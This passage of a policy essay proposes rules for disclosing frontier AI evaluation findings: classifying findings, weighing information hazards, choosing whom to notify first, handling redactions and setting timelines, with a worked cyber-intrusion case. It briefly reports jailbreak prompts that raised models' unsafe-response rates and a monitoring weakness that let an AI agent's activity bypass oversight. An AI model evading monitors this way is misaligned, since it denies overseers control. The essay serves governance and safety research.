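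A developer's breach of its safety framework is a violation only where the law makes the framework binding. The case for publishing the breach is strong either way, because the developer wrote the framework.

The fifth type should cover inaccurate statements without requiring proof of intent. A developer may have tested its model honestly but less skillfully than the reviewer. Readers need the correction whether or not the developer lied, and a regulator or court can decide that question later.

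If one test produces several of these findings, the reviewer rather than the developer should classify each one, because the category often determines whether a finding is published.

### Details that help attackers

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) also covers attention hazards, which arise when a report draws attention to a form of misuse that few people had considered. The Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts information from biology tests into three tiers by who should see it: the public, trusted experts only, or the developer alone.

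The hazardous part of a biology test is usually quite specific. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives three examples: detailed information on acquiring a weapon, on carrying out a critical step of an attack, and on little-known pathogens. Its sample test question blanks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows what kind of task the model faced, how long the hidden passages were and how difficult the question was relative to the rest of the test. An outside expert could learn a good deal from it without seeing the hazardous details.

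The reviewer's technique can be hazardous to disclose too. Reviewers use special prompts, tools and training to find out what a model can do at its best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. But an outside expert needs to know the technique to judge whether the test was any good.

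Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, show how a reviewer can apply these distinctions. They tested eight downloadable models with prompts designed to get around safeguards, which raised the share of unsafe responses from about 11 percent to 19 percent. They treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm. For each kind of harm, they asked:

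- how severe and widespread it could be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- whether the content has a lawful use
- whether attackers mainly lack information or materials
- how sophisticated the likely attackers are

They published an overall grade for each model and, for each kind of harm, a single result pooled across all eight models. They reserved the prompts and code for authorized auditors and researchers. Restricting access also makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test.

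Maple and colleagues do not expect to publish anything more detailed than pooled results for weapons that kill indiscriminately. But child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation. A drafter should therefore ask who could use a detail to protect people, as well as who could misuse it.

Other details only embarrass the developer, such as how long it ignored a warning or how many promised tests it skipped. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns of pressure to leave out a near miss because it did no harm, even if it revealed an important weakness. The reviewer can ask whether a detail would let someone do something harmful that they could not already do. If it would only lower readers' opinion of the developer, the reviewer should publish it.

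Whether to publish a finding can depend on whether the developer has fixed the problem. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could route an AI agent's activity around the company's monitoring. Before a fix, people could use this finding to avoid the monitor, but afterward it would mostly help other developers know what to check.

### Whom to tell first

The developer needs the full finding at once, including the method, because it can't reproduce or repair a problem from a summary. Charnock and colleagues recommend that one senior employee responsible for safety be formally accountable for the response. This makes it harder for the team that built a weak safeguard to keep the problem to itself.

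The main reason to tell the government early is that it may need time to prepare. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes that developers and reviewers report dangerous capabilities to a government coordinator. Before the public heard, the coordinator would alert the agencies able to respond. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency confirms this, and other agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

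The example optimistically assumes that the agencies act quickly and nothing leaks. The same proposal lists reasons developers avoid reporting. They fear that poor security outside the company will expose their trade secrets, and that some results could bring legal trouble, for instance if a model works out classified information.

Developers may promise very little if the choice is left to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that "aims" to inform the government when a model poses a serious risk that the developer has not addressed, but leaves itself free to choose what to share. A firmer rule would require the reviewer to tell one named government office within 24 hours of finding that a model has crossed its developer's limit. Less serious findings can wait for a regular report, so that the urgent ones stand out.

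A finding about one developer's model can matter to rival developers because their models may have the same capability or the same weak safeguard. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and found that recipients do not share reports by default. Someone who discovers a trick that works on several companies' models has to tell each company separately. The information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 is one possible channel. Sharing is harder for biological risks because, according to War on the Rocks, government and industry have no established way to exchange information about them.

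But if the reviewer tells a rival exactly how to draw out a dangerous capability, the rival also learns how to produce it, and perhaps something about the other company's model. The reviewer can avoid much of this by describing only the kind of task and offering to run the same test on the rival's model. The rival then learns whether its model has the problem without receiving the method.

### What the public should learn

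A public conclusion needs enough detail for readers to tell how serious it is. Most of the following items come from the checklist by McCaslin and colleagues, who expect that others could easily extend it from biology to cybersecurity:

- the developer and the exact version of the model
- the kind of harm that the test concerned
- the result, the developer's limit, and whether the developer set that limit before the test
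- the number of runs and the margin of error
- which safeguards were on
- any notable disagreement about what the result means
- how long the developer had to study the result before releasing the model

McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing any details the reviewer withholds to an independent party, such as a government institute, which then makes a public statement about them. This would help most where public reports have lacked detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the checklist and found them weak on examples of test material and on the techniques used to draw out capabilities.

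Naming the model is harder to justify when anyone can download it, because attackers can too and nobody can repair their copies. Skilled attackers could test such a model themselves, so secrecy mainly keeps the result from less skilled attackers and from businesses that rely on the model. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the warning, so naming the model is the better choice. For biological weapons, the reviewer could instead inform the government and the companies that host the model for download, and publish only the number of models that crossed a limit.

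### Who approves redactions

The developer knows best which details are sensitive, but it has the most to hide. A reviewer may not recognize a trade secret or a dangerous laboratory step. Government specialists can judge security risks but may be overcautious. An agency that allowed a release also has reason to avoid embarrassment.

Charnock and colleagues recommend narrow redaction rights, much like those in METR's October agreement with Anthropic. They also recommend that the reviewer say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. This matters because readers may suspect that redactions hide bad news, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns.

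*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a procedure for information hazards. A committee must complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the information, how and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do.
3. Whether redaction, pooled results or controlled access would be enough.
4. The level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
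5. A date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records the kind of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and who signed. Anyone affected can contest the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to lift the restriction on time.

A full committee may be too slow just before a release. A quicker version would let the developer request redactions and the reviewer decide. If they disagreed, a panel of one outside security expert and one government specialist would have three days to decide, and the disputed passage would stay redacted in the meantime. Nobody should be able to redact the conclusion, except to remove a model's name under the biological-weapons exception.

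### Delay and reply

How long disclosure is delayed should depend on what people can do with the time. A developer can use it to repair a safeguard, and rivals can use it to test their own models. There is no such reason to delay disclosing a breach of the safety framework or a false statement, beyond the few days a developer needs to check the facts.

The periods below are starting points that rest on judgment. The 30 and 90 days come from the deadlines for software flaws.

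| Finding | Public learns the conclusion | Public learns the method |
|---|---|---|
| Capability above the developer's limit | At release or after 30 days, whichever comes first | Only if a yearly review concludes that publication is safe |
| Weak safeguard | After the repair or after 30 days, whichever comes first | 30 days after the repair |
| Security flaw | After the repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first | 30 days after the repair |
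| Breach of the developer's framework | After 7 days | With the conclusion |
| False public statement | After 7 days, or at once if the developer already knew of the finding | With the conclusion |

The countdown to disclosure should start when the reviewer first tells the developer about the finding. If it started with the final report, either side could delay disclosure by prolonging the editing. Keeping the model for internal use should not stop the countdown, because the developer's own staff and AI agents could still misuse the capability. For downloadable models, the method for defeating a safeguard should stay private until a yearly review approves its release, since many copies will never receive the fix.

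The developer should have a chance to reply before publication. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer could publish a response stating which recommendations it accepts, who will carry them out and by when. A deadline for the reply prevents the developer from blocking publication by not responding. Maple and colleagues gave developers 14 days' notice and let them decline publication only if the model's license or terms of use prohibited such tests, and no developer did so.

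### If the developer releases the model anyway

The reviewer, the developer and any regulator need to settle a serious dispute about a downloadable model before release, because the developer cannot remove a capability from weights that people have already downloaded. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can repair a safeguard after release, and every user gets the repair at once.

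*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* considers three responses when a developer has breached its own framework. The developer could carry on, delay a release until it has fixed the most important problems, or delay until it has fixed all of them. The second seems the best fit, because few developers would accept a rule that delayed a release over a minor breach, such as a late document. But a company in a hurry may fix a problem inadequately, so the reviewer should test the fix before the delay ends.

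If the developer refuses to wait, the reviewer needs someone else to turn to. Charnock and colleagues propose that the reviewer first go to the senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and then, in exceptional cases such as an imminent threat to safety, to the government. The government would receive a largely unredacted account. They acknowledge that developers may resist this last step while reviews remain voluntary.

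Telling the government helps only if it can act on what it learns. ARI would let senior officials halt a release or withdraw a model from service by emergency order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could hardly assemble that evidence in three days if the reviewer had given them only a summary. ARI would also require a halt while the two sides disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, which especially suits downloadable models.

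Without such a law, publication is the main sanction left, so the agreement should let the reviewer publish its conclusion as soon as the developer releases the model, without asking permission again.

### A worked case

Suppose a reviewer tests a new model ten days before its release. The model breaks into a realistic company network in 6 of 10 runs. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards before release if the model succeeds in at least 5 of 10. The developer's own testers saw only 3 successes, and the developer states in its draft report that the model did not reach the limit. The developer will run the model on its own servers.

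The developer and the reviewer could both have tested honestly. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and 6 times or more in about another quarter. The developer might combine the results and argue that 9 successes in 20 runs is still below half. The reviewer might answer that it used better techniques, so its result is closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve. The framework should specify in advance how to combine tests. If it does not, the cautious reading is that one valid test at the limit is enough.

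On day 0, the reviewer has a capability finding. The draft is not yet a false public statement, and the developer has not yet breached its framework, but both could happen on day 10 if the developer releases the model unchanged.

The table shows when each audience would hear under rules like those of the three US bodies.

| Audience | Rule like INPO's | Rule like FINRA's | Rule like NERC's for cybersecurity |
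|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's managers | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Developer's board | About day 7, if managers resist | When managers tell it | When managers tell it |
| Government | If it asks to read the evaluation, or if the developer hides a violation | When the body chooses to share the case | Promptly, once the body suspects a violation |
| Rival developers | Within days, in a private warning | Later, in a general report without names | Later, in general lessons |
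| Public | Never | After day 40 at the earliest, and only if a formal case follows | Never |

Under the INPO-style rule, the chief executive would hear blunt criticism in private around day 3. If the managers ignored it, the reviewer could go to the board about four days later. That might well stop the release, but if it didn't, the public would read the inaccurate report on day 10 and have no reason to doubt it.

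A FINRA-style body would have little basis for charges before release, because the capability breaks no rule. The false statement might become a violation on day 10. Even if staff proposed charges that day, the developer would have 30 days to respond. If the body then chose an informal warning, the public would learn nothing.

The NERC-style rule would inform the government sooner if a binding rule were at stake, but would keep the whole case from the public. NERC's practice before 2020 would have fit poorly for a different reason: it might eventually have published how the model broke in while hiding the developer's name, which readers could probably guess in such a small industry.

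The comparison is a little unfair to FINRA and NERC, whose publication rules deal with violations after the event. A layered rule would be built for advance warning:

| Day | Developer | Government | Rival developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety chief gets the result and the method | | | |
| 1 | Board gets the conclusion | Named office gets the full evidence | | |
| 2 | Repeats the test | Begins its own check | Hear that a new model has passed a serious intrusion test, and can request the same test | |
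| 5 | Sends corrections, a reply and any redaction requests | Gets the reply | | |
| 8 | Learns the panel's decision on disputed redactions | Gets the final text | | |
| 10 | Releases the model or postpones | Learns which | Read the public conclusion, if there is a release | If there is a release, reads the conclusion, the reply and the redaction log |
| 30 | | | Read the conclusion, if the developer postponed | Reads the conclusion, if the developer postponed |

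The public version would name the model and report that it succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, against a limit of 5. It would also give the developer's figure of 3 in 10. It would state which safeguards were on and that a government institute had seen the withheld evidence. It would leave out the prompts, the tools and the steps the model took.

The developer might correct its report, strengthen the safeguards and release the model on day 10, if the reviewer has had time to test the changes. Readers would then learn that the model is capable of serious intrusions and that the developer responded. If the developer postpones the release instead, the conclusion appears by day 30.

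If the developer releases the model with the draft unchanged, the reviewer publishes all three findings that day. The developer knew about the test, so it gets no extra time to correct the false statement. Under a law like the one ARI proposes, officials could also issue an emergency order on day 9, which would lapse on day 12 unless they went to court.

If the developer had planned to let people download the model, day 10 would be too late for most of these remedies. In that case, the rule should bar release until the developer and reviewer resolve their disagreement.

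### Arguments for more secrecy

One argument for a more confidential rule is that reviews are mostly voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the publicity can refuse the next one. On this view, the public gives up a few accurate reports and gets safer models in return.

The argument from candor applies too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* adds that employees may keep quiet because their pay depends on a release, or because a record showing that the company knew of a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence.

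As in aviation, a rule can protect staff who speak up and still make the conclusion public. Keeping a report confidential may not remove the legal risk, because a court can order the company to hand it over.

The threat to refuse reviews is more serious. As the break-even calculation showed, a confidential rule can do better if publicity greatly reduces what the reviewer learns. Until a law requires reviews, a drafter may have to accept the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues discuss, which lets the developer block publication of the findings. The clause still requires public disclosure of the review's purpose and dates, so customers could at least ask why a review produced no report.

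### Arguments for more openness

The best objection to the rule is Cotra's, that readers need the evidence to reach their own verdict. In the worked case, readers would need to know the techniques to judge whether 6 successes or 3 is the better measure, but the rule withholds them. McCaslin and colleagues also give examples of companies in other industries that misled the public with selective evidence. One is the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years.

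An open rule would also warn people sooner. Under the layered rule, customers learn of a finding on the day of release, when the developer has already made its decision. Earlier publication would let them object while they could still influence that decision.

A drafter can address much of this by letting the reviewer withhold less. The reviewer could publish the number of runs, the scoring method and the safeguards, which rarely help an attacker. It could also give the evidence to a second, independent reviewer and publish any disagreement. In cybersecurity, it could release the details of an old test once newer models had made the task routine. Biology probably needs more caution, because society can't fix people's vulnerability to a pathogen the way it can fix software.

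Whether to allow earlier publication is harder to decide. A few days of privacy let the developer correct an honest mistake and let the government act before attackers hear of the capability. But privacy does very little good if the developer already intends to ignore the finding. The rule could therefore let the reviewer publish as soon as the developer confirms in writing that it will release the model without changes.

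### Signs that the rule is failing

Someone other than the developer or the reviewer should check each year whether the rule still works. Each of the warning signs below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may be wrong | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More findings fall into categories that stay private | The reviewer is reclassifying findings to avoid publication | The tests have changed | Ask a second person to classify a sample without knowing the first result |
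| Redactions grow, or review dates pass without a decision | Secrecy has become a habit | Models have become more dangerous | Compare the reasons in the log with the withheld text |
| Staff report fewer problems | They fear publicity or retaliation | There are fewer problems | Run an anonymous survey and compare reports with known incidents |
| Developers raise their limits shortly before or after a test | They are avoiding a finding | They have better evidence about the risk | Publish the date of each change and the reason for it |
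| Reviews end early, or developers change reviewers after criticism | They are looking for a lenient reviewer | The reviewer lacked staff or skills | Interview the departing reviewer |
| Published conclusions never contradict a developer | Reviewers are softening their drafts | Developers correct their reports in time | Compare first drafts with final versions |
| Attackers copy a technique soon after a report appears | The rule is too open | They found it independently | Compare their methods with the published details |

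The industry has so few leading developers that a single year's figures may mean little. A fall from four staff reports to two could easily be chance. The checker would learn more from reading the two reports, and asking employees whether they know of a third problem that nobody reported, than from the count.
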